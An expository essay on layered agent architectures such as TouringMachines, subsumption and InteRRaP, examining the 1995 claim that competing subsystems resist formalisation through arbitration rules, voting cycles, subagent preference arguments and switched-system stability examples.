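# Agents built from competing subsystems: why they resist formal analysis, and whether it matters

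## Layered agents and the complaint made about them in 1995

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. A thermostat is about the simplest example, and a robot crossing a crowded room is a better one. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey still cited for its definitions, lists four requirements: an agent runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. Quick response and the pursuit of goals conflict, because working out how to reach a distant goal takes time. Much of the history of agent design consists of attempts to build machines that do both.

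An agent architecture is the set of parts that make up an agent and the rules by which they interact. Wooldridge and Jennings quote two definitions. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling defines an architecture as a specific collection of software or hardware modules, which designers usually draw as boxes, with arrows for the flow of data and control. Pattie Maes also requires the modules and their interactions to specify how sensor data and the agent's current internal state determine its next action and next state, which a diagram of boxes and arrows can leave largely unspecified.

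Ferguson (1992), in *TouringMachines*, built a small simulated traffic world with junctions, kerbs, walls, traffic lights and obstacles. Each car in it must both keep off the kerb and reach a destination on time. It starts with a map of the roads but has no information about where the other cars are, where they are heading, or what may be blocking the way. It can sense only within a limited range, and it communicates only by signalling before it turns or overtakes.

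Keeping off the kerb takes hardly any computation. Under Ferguson's rule, a moving car that comes within a threshold distance of a kerb ahead (half a metre in the example settings) steers away at the same angle at which it approached. Arriving on time requires planning, because the car's sensors can't detect a deadline. The car has to choose a route from its map, estimate how long the route will take, and change its plans if a slow vehicle holds it up.

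### Why planning was too slow and reacting too short-sighted

The older tradition would have given both jobs to a deliberative subsystem, a part that reasons over an explicit model of the world to choose or plan actions. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history by one of the participants, describes the dominant scheme of the time as "sense-plan-act". Sensors feed a world model, a planner uses the model and a goal to plan actions, and an execution system carries them out. Information flows only in that direction. An early example is Shakey, a mobile robot developed at the research institute SRI from 1966 through 1972. According to *Shakey the Robot*, it had a limited ability to perceive and model its environment and could perform tasks that required planning.

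STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, uses the method in its simplest form. It takes a symbolic description of the present situation, a description of the goal, and a list of actions, each with the conditions that must hold before it and those that will hold after it. The program looks for actions whose after-conditions match the goal and assembles a sequence that leads from the present situation to the goal. For the car, the actions would include driving along a particular road or turning right at a particular junction.

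This works in a static world. Ferguson points out that the classical planners assumed their knowledge was complete and current, and that nothing would change unless they changed it. In traffic both assumptions fail within seconds. The computation is also slow, and not only because of 1980s hardware. First-order logic, the standard language for such world models, is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from the others. Many of the more modest algorithms that planners relied on were intractable, meaning that the time they needed grew explosively with the size of the problem. In the mid-1980s David Chapman published theoretical results on planning, which Wooldridge and Jennings took to indicate that even the refined planners would be unusable when time was short.

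An outdated plan can be worse than a late one. If one step doesn't turn out as planned, the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase the robot to hit its emergency stop. Later planners checked their progress and replanned when something went wrong. Ferguson thought this would probably not be enough where replanning is frequent, because each new plan also takes time.

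The opposite approach does away with planning. A reactive subsystem quickly maps what the agent senses to an action, as the kerb rule does. In 1986 Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed the subsumption architecture, which builds the entire agent from a stack of simple behaviours with no symbolic model of the world. Robots built this way moved around the laboratory without collisions while the planning robots were still computing. Brooks held that intelligence could be emergent, meaning behaviour of the whole agent that no single subsystem was written to produce.

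The best-known product of this work, a robot called Herbert, was supposed to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. Gat could find no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly, and wrote that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat designed a competing architecture and so was not a neutral judge, but there are reasons to expect purely reactive robots to be limited in this way. One that relies on sonar can run into a wall when the sound glances off at an angle and produces no echo. A robot with even a short memory could infer that the wall it detected a moment ago is probably still there.

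Ferguson set out what a purely reactive design takes for granted:

- Everything the agent needs in order to pick its next action is present in its surroundings and easy to identify.
- The agent has no overall constraint on its task, such as a deadline, that it must reason about while running.
- A fixed ranking, built in beforehand, can capture all the agent's priorities.

The kerb rule meets these conditions, but the deadline does not. A car with only reactive rules might drive for hours without touching a kerb and never reach its destination.

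So designers began to combine the two in hybrid architectures, which contain both reactive and deliberative subsystems. (In control theory, a "hybrid system" is instead one that mixes continuous change with sudden jumps.) In most such designs the subsystems are layers, ordered from fast and concrete to slow and abstract. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System had already mixed planning with quick reactions in 1987. In robotics, Gat traces the move to a practical problem with two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, the first of them finished in 1989. They could fetch objects reliably over dozens of trials, but giving them a different task meant rewriting their control program.

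At least three groups, working more or less independently, then published much the same remedy in 1991. Their designs had a fast feedback controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and between them a sequencer that chose which behaviour the controller should run. The principle Gat saw in this was that computations that keep no memory belong in the controller, those that rely on memories of the past belong in the sequencer, and those that rely on predictions belong in the planner. This convergence is some evidence that the design meets a real need, though the groups were not wholly separate. Gat's sequencer built on a 1989 thesis by James Firby, which already contained a sketch of the three layers.

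Ferguson's car also has three layers: a reactive layer for emergencies such as kerbs, a planning layer for the route, and a modelling layer that anticipates conflicts with other cars. All three run at once, and each has its own connection to the sensors and issues its own driving commands, whereas in Gat's design the planner supplies plans and the sequencer decides when to call on it. Each of Ferguson's layers is therefore an activity-producing subsystem, a part that by itself continually proposes actions for the whole agent. If the route calls for a tight turn that brings the car within half a metre of the kerb, the planning layer proposes turning in and the reactive layer proposes steering away. The mechanism that decides between them is called the arbiter.

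Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, still uses the same three categories (reactive, deliberative, hybrid) to classify agents built on large language models, and argues that many modern agents have a layered design, though it is not called that.

### The passage in the survey

Wooldridge and Jennings reviewed designs of all these kinds, and at the end of the review they asked what theory, if any, lies behind each. Deliberative architectures came off best, because symbol processing is close enough to mathematical logic that a logical system can often represent what the program does. Even there the fit was looser than it sounds. The survey's main example is a logic of belief, desire and intention that Rao and Georgeff had related to an abstract version of the Procedural Reasoning System, and Wooldridge and Jennings note that nobody had made the relationship between the logic and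 the architecture formal. Some reactive designs had a clear theory too, among them situated automata, which a compiler produces from a logical specification. Hybrids are the hard case. The passage about them is only a few sentences long, but it contains four separate claims:

1. Hybrid architectures tend to be ad hoc. Their structure makes sense as engineering, but it is unclear how to reason about them or what theory they rest on.
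2. Architectures with several independent activity-producing subsystems, competing in real time for control of the agent, "seem to defy attempts at formalisation".
3. Without a good theoretical model of an agent or an architecture, "we shall never really understand why it works".
4. Results are then likely to be hard to generalise, and hard to reproduce in other domains.

The charge of being ad hoc applies to hybrids in general, despite the concession that their structure is well motivated. A page earlier in the survey, the outstanding problem with hybrids is given as combining the subsystems cleanly within a well-motivated control framework. Together, the two remarks suggest that designers had good reasons for their choice of layers but much weaker ones for their choice of arbiter.

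The claim about formalisation is narrower. It excludes designs like Gat's, where the planner does not compete for control. It closely fits TouringMachines, since Wooldridge and Jennings describe each of that system's layers, in almost the same words, as an independent, activity-producing process. They name no system in the sentence making the claim, and they cite no failed attempt at formalisation and no proof that it is impossible. "Seem to defy" describes the state of the literature in 1995, and later work could overturn the claim.

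Wooldridge and Jennings report the remaining two claims without endorsing them. They write that it is "a matter of debate" whether the lack of a formal account is a serious disadvantage, and they introduce the point about understanding as "one argument". They do not give the opposing argument. The nearest thing to evidence in the survey concerns purely reactive systems. Anecdotal accounts suggested that developers had to craft each one by hand through long experimentation, which Wooldridge and Jennings thought unlikely to work for large systems. Ferguson's thesis suggests what the missing opposing argument might be. Ferguson describes a "fairly pragmatic" approach of building the agent, putting it in an instrumented simulation, varying its settings and surroundings, and observing what it does.

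The claim about formalisation also differs from the claim about understanding. These designs are supposedly hard to formalise, and understanding them supposedly requires a good theoretical model, but building such a model is the same as formalising the design on only one reading of "formalise".

### Three things "formalise" can mean

On the weakest reading, formalising an agent means giving an operational description, an exact account of each step its program takes. Every agent that runs on a computer is already largely formalised in this sense, because its source code is such an account. Ferguson's thesis lists all seven of the car's reactive rules, with example thresholds. A mathematician may want the meaning of each step in a cleaner notation than code, and providing that can be hard work. But if formalising meant only this, the claim that competing designs defy it would be difficult to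 take seriously. An operational description also explains less than one might hope. Wooldridge and Jennings themselves note elsewhere in the survey that someone with a complete technical description of a computer would still hardly use it to explain why a menu appears when a user clicks on an icon.

A more demanding reading is verification, which means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computer search, that a system has a stated property. How useful the proof is depends on the property. Ferguson designed each component of the car to finish within a constant time so that the car would always respond to what it senses within a fixed time. That does not guarantee that the car never hits anything. Ferguson concedes that it might still collide in a fast or cluttered enough world, because its layers need some minimum time to respond. A proof of the response time would be useful, but it would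 not show whether the car ever reaches its destination.

On the strongest reading, the complaint is that these agents lack an underlying theory, a general model from which one could derive what an agent will do and why, without running it. For the car, one could use such a theory to predict from the road layout, the traffic and the settings whether the car arrives on time, and to identify which features of the design account for that. The theory would also cover untried cases, such as a kerb threshold of one metre instead of half a metre. Ferguson had no such theory, and wrote that nobody could determine the cars' precise action sequences and long-term behaviour in advance with absolute certainty. Part of that uncertainty comes from the surroundings rather than the architecture, since another car may block the road and no theory of the first car could predict that. It is therefore fair to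 ask only for a theory that predicts what the car will do in given surroundings.

Wooldridge and Jennings complain that it is unclear how to reason about hybrids and that the theory underlying them is unclear, so they want more than an operational description. Their argument about understanding depends on the lack of a clear theory. Writing down the exact semantics of a layered agent, or proving that it always brakes in time, formalises something but does not by itself answer that argument. People may also be able to understand an agent well enough by other means, in which case the lack of an underlying theory might do little practical harm.

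## How competing layers are kept from conflicting

An arbiter can be as simple as a fixed list of priorities. Brooks's subsumption architecture is the best-known design of this kind. In a later textbook chapter, Wooldridge reduces it to a formal model small enough to check by hand.

### Subsumption: a fixed order of priority

In the model, a behaviour is a pair (c, a), where c is a set of percepts (possible sensor readings) and a is an action. The behaviour fires, meaning that it proposes its action, whenever the agent's current percept is in c. An inhibition relation ranks the behaviours. It has to be a total order: of any two behaviours exactly one inhibits the other, and if b₁ inhibits b₂ and b₂ inhibits b₃, then b₁ also inhibits b₃. To choose an action, the program takes these steps:

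1. It collects all the behaviours that fire on the current percept.
2. For each of them, it checks whether any other behaviour in the collection inhibits it.
3. It returns the action of the one that no other inhibits. If there is no such behaviour, it returns "null" and the agent does nothing.

With n behaviours, the checking takes at most n(n − 1) comparisons, or 90 for an agent with ten behaviours. Wooldridge gives the running time as O(n²), meaning it grows no faster than the square of n, where n is here the larger of the number of behaviours and the number of percepts. If the programmer stores the behaviours in order of priority, the agent can take the first one that fires, which is faster. Designers can also build the logic into hardware, so that the agent selects an action within nanoseconds.

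The chapter's worked example comes from Luc Steels. Robots collect rock samples on a distant planet and bring them back to a mothership, whose radio signal gets stronger as they approach it. Each robot has five rules, with the highest priority first:

1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples and at the ship, drop them.
3. If carrying samples and away from the ship, move towards the stronger signal.
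4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. In any case, move randomly.

When a loaded robot is far from the ship, with a boulder in front of it and a second sample beside it, rules 1, 3, 4 and 5 all fire, and the robot turns away from the boulder. Once it is clear of the boulder, it heads home and leaves the second sample behind, because rule 3 outranks rule 4. If the designer swapped the priority of those two rules, the robot would pick up every further sample it came across before going home, even though the arbiter would work exactly as before.

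These rules solve the problem only if the robot's sensors stop detecting samples once it has delivered them, for instance because the samples go into a hold. Otherwise, when the robot drops a sample at the ship, it is no longer carrying anything but still detects the sample, so rule 4 fires and it picks the sample up again. Rule 2 then makes it drop the sample, and the robot repeats the two actions forever. Wooldridge writes that it is not difficult to see how the rules solve the problem, but studying the rules and their order cannot show whether delivered samples stay detectable, because that depends on the ship.

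The model gives lower layers priority over higher ones, but in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the paper in which Brooks introduced the architecture, higher layers can override lower ones by suppressing their outputs, while the lower layers keep running. The modules are also asynchronous, with no common clock. According to Müller's *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents* (1998), a higher layer can replace a lower layer's input with its own data or remove the lower layer's output, in both cases for a length of time the programmer has set in advance. Müller says that whether the robot pursues its larger goals while still attending to emergencies depends crucially on how the designer programs these links. The O(n²) result therefore applies to the textbook model and does not show that the behaviour of Brooks's robots was equally easy to work out.

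### TouringMachines: deleting inputs and commands

In Ferguson's simulated car, which layer takes priority depends on what the car perceives at that moment and on its current beliefs, desires and intentions, which the program stores as explicit statements. Ferguson gave the layers no fixed order because any such order would cause problems. The reactive layer normally keeps the car off the lane markings, so if it always came first, the car could never cross one to overtake. If the planning layer always came first, the car could ignore a sudden obstacle.

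The car runs in short cycles called timeslices. At the start of each, its sensors fill a buffer with a record for every object they detect, including its type, position and speed. Each layer works on these records and submits at most one command, such as a change of speed or direction. At the end of the timeslice, the car carries out at most one of the commands.

The arbiter is a set of if-then rules that intervene at both ends of the cycle. Censor rules apply at the start and delete chosen records from the input of a chosen layer. Suppressor rules apply at the end and delete commands. (Wooldridge's explanation swaps the two words, although the example printed beside it has the right label.)

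Suppose the car is moving towards a kerb 0.4 metres ahead, at an angle of 20 degrees. The kerb rule fires because the distance is below its half-metre threshold, and it proposes a turn of 40 degrees. If there is also an obstacle 0.9 metres ahead, the obstacle rule fires too, because its threshold is one metre. The reactive layer has its own small arbiter, which keeps only the command triggered by the nearest object. Here that is the kerb, so the layer submits the 40-degree turn.

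If the planning layer submits a turn towards the kerb and another layer submits a conflicting command, a suppressor rule must delete one of the two, and the designer must have written that rule beforehand. In Ferguson's example, the reactive layer proposes steering away from a lane marking when the car's current intention is to overtake. The suppressor rule deletes that command and any command from one of the other two layers, so at most one command remains.

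The example censor rule deletes any sensor record of an object named obstacle-6 from the reactive layer's input, while the planning and modelling layers still receive it. This is meant to leave the obstacle to a layer that can handle it better, but it also removes a safeguard. The rule checks only that obstacle-6 is in the buffer, not that another layer has a plan for avoiding it. If the responsible layer is late or mistaken, the car has no emergency response for this object alone.

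Each layer can otherwise run as if it alone controlled the car. Ferguson considers this the scheme's main attraction because it lets a designer program and test the layers separately. After each action, however, the car's effectors send a message to the layer whose command they carried out, so the planning layer can distinguish a turn it ordered from a swerve it did not order.

Ferguson assumes that the designer has written the suppressor rules so that at most one fires in any situation and at most one command is left afterwards. The car's whole behaviour depends on this assumption, but the framework does not enforce it, so someone has to check the rules. For complex applications, Müller considers writing a consistent set of such rules "a very hard problem" in itself, because any layer may interact with any other, either by responding to the same percepts or by proposing incompatible actions.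 Müller had designed a competing architecture, but his objection is consistent with Ferguson's own description.

### InteRRaP: passing control up and down

Müller's alternative, InteRRaP, also has three layers but uses no global control rules. *Unifying Control in a Layered Agent Architecture* (Fischer, Müller and Pischel, 1995) calls the lowest the behaviour-based layer. It holds "patterns of behaviour" that cover both quick reactions and routine procedures. The middle layer plans for the agent itself, and the top layer plans jointly with other agents. Only the lowest layer deals with the sensors and effectors.

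Suppose two such robots meet in an aisle too narrow for them to pass. Each robot's behaviour-based layer receives the percept. If one of its stored patterns fits, such as stepping around an object, the layer carries it out. If none fits, the layer sends an "upward activation request" to the local planning layer, which looks for a plan the robot could carry out alone, perhaps another route. If the local planning layer finds none, it passes the request to the cooperative layer, which selects a negotiation protocol and a strategy and works out a joint plan with the other robot.

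A higher layer becomes active only when the one below it cannot deal with the situation, so there are no rival commands for an arbiter to choose between. Execution then runs back down the layers, by what Müller calls "downward commitment posting". The cooperative layer produces a partial plan that includes commands for keeping the two robots in step, the local planning layer turns this plan into calls to stored patterns, and the behaviour-based layer produces the movements.

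Instead of relying on an arbiter, each layer has to judge its own competence, and the design depends on how good that judgement is. If the behaviour-based layer has a pattern that seems to fit but is wrong for the occasion, it makes no request to the higher layers, and the agent never uses a better plan that they could have found. Wooldridge also points out that because control has to travel through the layers, a failure in any one of them is likely to have serious consequences for the whole agent. In Ferguson's car, by contrast, the reactive layer can keep working after the planner has failed.

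Müller concedes that letting the layers run concurrently "would certainly be useful", but argues that this flexibility requires sophisticated coordination mechanisms. The 1995 complaint about formalisation largely doesn't apply to InteRRaP, because its designers removed most of the competition between layers.

### Counting the combinations

Wooldridge quantifies the difference in a discussion that he acknowledges draws heavily on earlier work by Müller and colleagues. He takes an agent with n layers, each of which can suggest m different actions. If all the layers compete, any suggestion from one layer can coincide with any suggestion from each of the others, so the designer must potentially consider mⁿ combinations. If each layer instead communicates only with its neighbours, there are n − 1 points of contact, each with m² possible pairs of suggestions, for a total of at most m²(n − 1).

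The table shows both counts for m = 10. The last column gives the number of pairs of suggestions when all the layers compete but the designer looks at only two layers at a time. This number, which is not from the chapter, is m² multiplied by the number of pairs of layers, n(n − 1)/2.

| Layers | All compete | Neighbours only | All compete, taken in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
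| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 400 | 1,000 |

Most of the gap thus comes from counting different things, since the figure of 100,000 counts complete combinations of five suggestions, while the figure of 400 counts pairs. If we count pairs in both cases, competition makes the designer's job with five layers two and a half times as large, not 250 times. The figure of 400, which covers only neighbouring layers, also assumes that the designer can examine each point of contact separately. If what the bottom layer does with a command depends on how the top layer arrived at it, the designer must consider some of the longer combinations too.

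Settling conflicts between pairs of layers can still leave a conflict among three. Suppose the designer of Ferguson's car decides that, in some situation, the reactive layer should override the planning layer, the planning layer should override the modelling layer, and the modelling layer should override the reactive layer. Each decision may be sensible, but when all three layers submit a command, each command is overridden by another. Given this circular relation, Wooldridge's selection procedure would find no behaviour free of inhibition and return "null", and the car would do nothing. This is why the model requires a total order, in which settling the pairs also settles every larger combination.

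It also shows that the count of mⁿ does not prove that a set of competing layers is impossible to analyse. An agent with five layers, ten possible suggestions per layer and a fixed ranking has 100,000 combinations of suggestions, but one rule covers them all: the agent carries out the suggestion of the highest-ranked layer that makes one. The count measures the work facing a designer who has to treat the combinations case by case because no general rule fits them. It is a fair estimate of how hard it is to write Ferguson's suppressor rules, where the right answer varies with the situation.

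An agent with a simple selection rule can still be hard to understand. The rock-collecting robot has only five rules in a strict order, yet its success depends on whether delivered samples stay visible. Wooldridge observes that designers can build effective agents with small numbers of behaviours, typically fewer than ten layers, but that with many layers the interactions become too complex to understand. His claim concerns what happens over time, as each action changes what the agent senses next. The counts describe only a single moment of choice, so they neither support nor contradict it.

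Another way to reduce the designer's burden is to limit what can compete at any moment. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Joanna Bryson argues for arranging behaviours in hierarchies and fixed sequences, so that the context determines which actions are candidates. Once an agent has settled on a strategy, actions from other strategies are unlikely to interfere. The agent loses some of its ability to react to anything at any time, but Bryson argues that for complex agents this ability may not justify the complexity it adds. Early hierarchical designs had great difficulty in changing environments, so the simplification has a real drawback.

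### Can the layers add up to one set of preferences?

A layered agent would be much easier to analyse if one could ignore its layers and treat it as a single chooser with a stable ranking of outcomes. Decision theorists express such a ranking as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. A utility function for Ferguson's car would supply much of the underlying theory that Wooldridge and Jennings found missing, because anyone who knew the function and the available options could predict the car's choice without running the program.

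Any program that behaves predictably has a ranking in a trivial sense, because an analyst can assign 1 to whatever the program does in each situation and 0 to everything else, but this only restates the behaviour. A useful ranking has to stay the same from one choice to the next, so that the analyst can learn about some choices by observing others.

Layers that each have a perfectly stable ranking can fail to produce one together. Suppose a lorry has stopped in front of the car, which can brake (a), steer around the lorry (b) or carry on (c). The layers might rank these actions as follows:

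- Reactive layer: a, b, c. Stopping is safest, and carrying on is the most dangerous.
- Planning layer: b, c, a. Steering around loses no time, and stopping loses the most.
- Modelling layer: c, a, b. The lorry is about to move off, and steering around it would bring the car into the path of an oncoming vehicle.

If the arbiter takes a majority vote between two actions at a time, braking beats steering, because the reactive and modelling layers both rank it higher. Steering beats carrying on, with the votes of the reactive and planning layers, and carrying on beats braking, with the votes of the planning and modelling layers. These results form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give braking a higher number than steering, steering a higher number than carrying on, and carrying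 on a higher number than braking.

The action such a car takes depends on the order of the votes. If the arbiter first compares braking with steering and then compares the winner with carrying on, the car carries on. If it starts with steering and carrying on, the car brakes, and if it starts with carrying on and braking, the car steers around the lorry. Someone with the program's source code could still predict the action exactly, so the operational description is complete. But they could derive that prediction only from the voting procedure, not from a ranking of the three actions.

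None of the three architectures described above uses such a vote. The example shows only that sensible parts do not guarantee a sensible whole, and that the result depends on the arbiter. A fixed ranking of layers prevents the circle, because the highest layer with a preference determines the outcome alone. The other layers then have no influence, even when their preferences are strong and that layer's is slight.

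John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, examined a different arbiter in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, a committee that changes its situation only if no member vetoes the change. For example, two people might share a pizza when one cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. They will refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Their joint preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options the group ranks neither above the other and keeps whatever it has. This differs from indifference, because indifferent people would accept either swap.

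Incomplete preferences are less harmful than circular ones. A group with circular preferences may pay a little for each swap and end up where it started. The committee never does that, because each swap it accepts leaves every member at least as well off. Wentworth argued that, conversely, any preferences without circles over finitely many options, complete or not, match those of some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes. A system of competing parts could therefore be consistent and still have no utility function of its own.

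In the lorry example, the veto removes the circle but can leave the car driving towards the lorry. For every pair of actions, at least one layer objects to the change. If the car is carrying on, the modelling layer vetoes both braking and steering, so the car carries on. Keeping the present option is dangerous here, although it was harmless in the pizza example.

Four years later Wentworth reversed the 2019 conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members of such a committee do better by making a contract, and that the contract gives the group complete preferences. Their example is again a pizza, which two people have to choose together, and they score the toppings like this:

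| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

A few times in a row, someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with a randomly chosen one, and both have to agree to the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, which would lose him a point, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni for the same reason. The pair can therefore get stuck with mushroom or anchovy. If each gave up that one veto, they could move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni. David's score would go from 1 to 3 to 2 and John's from 2 to 1 to 3, so both would finish a point higher. The pair would also have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

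The deal can still be unfair if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. If there were many chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni and few to move from mushroom to anchovy, David would mostly lose. Wentworth and Lorell address this by making the contract random. Each person gives up the veto only with a certain probability, with the two probabilities set so that the group ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The group then has pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both people prefer.

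Such a contract is available whenever a group prefers some option B to an option A and does not rank a third option C against either. If no such three options exist, a utility function can already represent the group's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. They present this as an informal argument and list its gaps. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, their valuations may change as time runs out or as they learn more, and if they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that they all find attractive.

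Ferguson's layers cannot negotiate contracts, but a designer can do it for them, as Wentworth and Lorell mention. The suppressor rule for overtaking is roughly such a contract. It overrides the reactive layer's response to lane markings in certain circumstances, presumably because the car as a whole does better that way. To set the terms well, the designer would have to know how often each kind of situation will come up, just as the terms of the pizza contract depend on how often each offer comes up. This is much of the information the designer lacks in traffic full of other vehicles whose intentions are unknown. Censor rules add to the problem of differing beliefs because, by design, they give the reactive and planning layers different information about obstacle-6, and the layers' proposals may conflict for that reason alone.

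Both essays also leave out the real-time competition that the 1995 complaint was about. In their examples, offers arrive one by one, the committee can take as long as it likes over each, and the pizza does not change while the members decide. In a car, the layers need different amounts of time, and the road changes while they compute. Suppose the arbiter in the lorry example compares braking with steering first, and the modelling layer has not finished by the end of the timeslice. The reactive layer votes for braking and the planning layer for steering. If the arbiter breaks ties in favour of the reactive layer, braking wins this vote and the next, and the car brakes. With a faster processor, the modelling layer would have voted in time and the car would have carried on, even though the three rankings and the road were the same.

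## Timing, switching and the limits of proof

In the lorry example, the modelling layer's vote reached the arbiter too late. A proposal can also arrive in time but be out of date. A planner reads the sensors at time t₁, works out the best action for that situation and delivers it at time t₂. If the road has changed in between, the action may no longer be the best one, or even a safe one. Wooldridge calls an agent calculatively rational if the action it chooses was optimal when it began to decide. This property is valuable when t₂ − t₁ is tiny, but worth little where the surroundings change faster than the agent can decide. At 5 metres per second, a car whose planner takes a fifth of a second travels a metre while planning, twice the half-metre threshold of Ferguson's kerb rule.

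In a layered agent, the other layers can also make a plan out of date. While the planner computes a turn, the reactive layer may steer around an obstacle, so the turn starts from a position and heading that the planner did not take into account. Each layer's command was right for the situation when that layer began computing it. A designer can have the planner attach conditions to its commands, such as "only if the left lane is clear", and have the arbiter check them on arrival. These checks catch commands that have become dangerous, but not those that are merely no longer the best, because finding those would mean planning again.

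Layers can run at very different speeds. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, drew on a symposium of robot builders that they had co-chaired that year. They compared layered robots with the psychologist Allen Newell's time bands for human action, which run from 1–10 milliseconds to minutes or hours for reasoning. The middle layer of a three-layer robot was supposed to keep the fast and slow layers in step, but Hexmoor and Kortenkamp wrote that the mechanics of this were "still unknown". Most architectures could not guarantee that they would meet a deadline. They ran their control rules as quickly as possible, and their builders hoped that this was fast enough. One exception was CIRCA, which built plans with guaranteed execution times.

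### Counting the possible orders

Layers that run at the same time can also interfere with each other through shared data. For example, in a car without Ferguson's timeslices, two layers might both be able to set the target speed, which is currently 10 metres per second. The planning layer reads this value and starts calculating a small increase. The reactive layer then detects an obstacle and sets the target to 0. A moment later the planning layer writes 11, and the car accelerates towards the obstacle. If the planning layer had written its value first, the car would have stopped.

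The number of possible orders is easy to calculate. Let n layers each carry out k steps, with each layer's own steps in a fixed sequence. If all nk steps could occur in any order, there would be (nk)! orders. But only one of the k! arrangements of each layer's steps is allowed, so we divide by k! once for every layer:

(nk)! / (k!)ⁿ

Two layers of five steps each can interleave in 252 orders. Three layers of five steps each can interleave in 15!/(5!)³ = 756,756 orders, and three layers of ten steps each in about 5.55 trillion.

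No test programme could cover trillions of orders, but few of them are likely to differ in any way that matters. If the planner adds two numbers in its own memory while the reactive layer reads a sonar, the car does the same thing whichever step comes first, so an analyst can treat the two orders as one. Ferguson's timeslices reduce the number of distinct cases much further. If the layers share no other data and the arbiter looks at their commands only at the end of the timeslice, all that matters is which of the three layers have finished, and there are only 2³ = 8 possibilities. Brooks's modules have no common clock, so their designer can't simplify the problem in this way.

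The formula also ignores how long each step takes. Two runs with the same order of steps can end differently because the car has travelled farther in one of them.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

Even with no delays at all, switching between good controllers can produce a bad result. Control theorists have studied this in systems much simpler than Ferguson's car. Let two numbers, x and y, describe how far a machine is from its target, so that the target is the point (0, 0). Two controllers can drive the machine, and x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change:

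- Controller A: x′ = −x + 10y, y′ = −100x − y
- Controller B: x′ = −x + 100y, y′ = −10x − y

In both, the terms −x and −y pull the machine towards the target, and the other terms make it circle the target clockwise. To check that A works when used alone, take the quantity V_A = 10x² + y², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change under A is

V_A′ = 20x(−x + 10y) + 2y(−100x − y) = −20x² − 2y² = −2V_A.

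V_A therefore shrinks steadily to zero, and the machine settles at the target. The same calculation works for B with V_B = x² + 10y². Control theorists call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.

Without the pull towards the target, V_A would stay constant under A, and the machine would travel around an ellipse √10 ≈ 3.16 times as tall as it is wide. Under B the ellipse would be 3.16 times as wide as it is tall. Now let the arbiter use A whenever xy is negative and B whenever xy is positive, and start the machine at (1, 0):

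1. Under A, y becomes negative, so A stays in control for a quarter turn, until the machine crosses the vertical axis. The tall ellipse takes it to (0, −3.16).
2. Then x becomes negative too, so xy is positive and B takes over. The wide ellipse stretches the distance by another factor of 3.16 and takes the machine to (−10, 0).
3. The pull towards the target reduces this a little. Both controllers circle at √(10 × 100) ≈ 31.6 radians per unit of time, so half a turn takes π/31.6 ≈ 0.099 units. In that time the pull multiplies the distance by e^(−0.099) ≈ 0.905.

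Each half turn therefore multiplies the machine's distance from the target by 10 × 0.905 ≈ 9.05. After one unit of time, the machine is about four billion times as far from the target as it was at the start.

The pair is a version of an example in Branicky's *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (1995), sped up ten times. Branicky used the example to show that stable controllers do not guarantee a stable system, and pointed out that exchanging the two controllers' roles makes the system stable. The system is also stable under a third rule, in which A acts on one side of a straight line through the target and B acts on the other. Each controller then acts for exactly half a turn, which takes the machine to the opposite side of the target. Whatever the shape of the ellipse, only the pull affects how the distance changes from one switch to the next. The table gives the distance after half a turn for a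 machine that starts on a switching line at distance 1.

| Arbiter's rule | Distance after half a turn |
|---|---|
| A where xy is negative, B where xy is positive | 9.05 |
| A on one side of a line, B on the other | 0.905 |
| B where xy is negative, A where xy is positive | 0.0905 |

The controllers are identical in all three rows, so a designer could not find out which row applies by testing them separately. This weakens Ferguson's case for developing the layers independently. Conversely, Lin and Antsaklis (2009) note in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that careful switching between unstable subsystems can make the whole stable.

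However, the example counts against the 1995 complaint, because this very small agent does have an underlying theory. Its two subsystems compete for control of one machine, and a page of algebra shows what the machine will do under each arbiter and why.

### What the remedies ask of the designer

The most powerful remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single quantity that falls whichever controller is acting. No sequence of switches can then make it rise, so the designer may choose any arbiter. It resembles the shared utility function that layers may lack, since every layer reduces the same quantity. The pair above has no such function, because at least one switching rule makes the machine diverge. V_A, for example, changes at a rate of −2V_A + 1,980xy under B, so it can rise steeply when xy is positive, which is where the bad rule uses B.

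The designer has to find the common function, if there is one. For linear controllers, standard programs can search for a quadratic one (a sum of terms in x², xy and y²), though Lin and Antsaklis warn that the search may become ineffective as the number of subsystems grows. They also give a pair of linear systems that is stable under every possible switching although no quadratic function falls for both, so a failed search does not prove that a system is unstable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern of switching and still fail under an irregular one, so checking repeating patterns is not enough.

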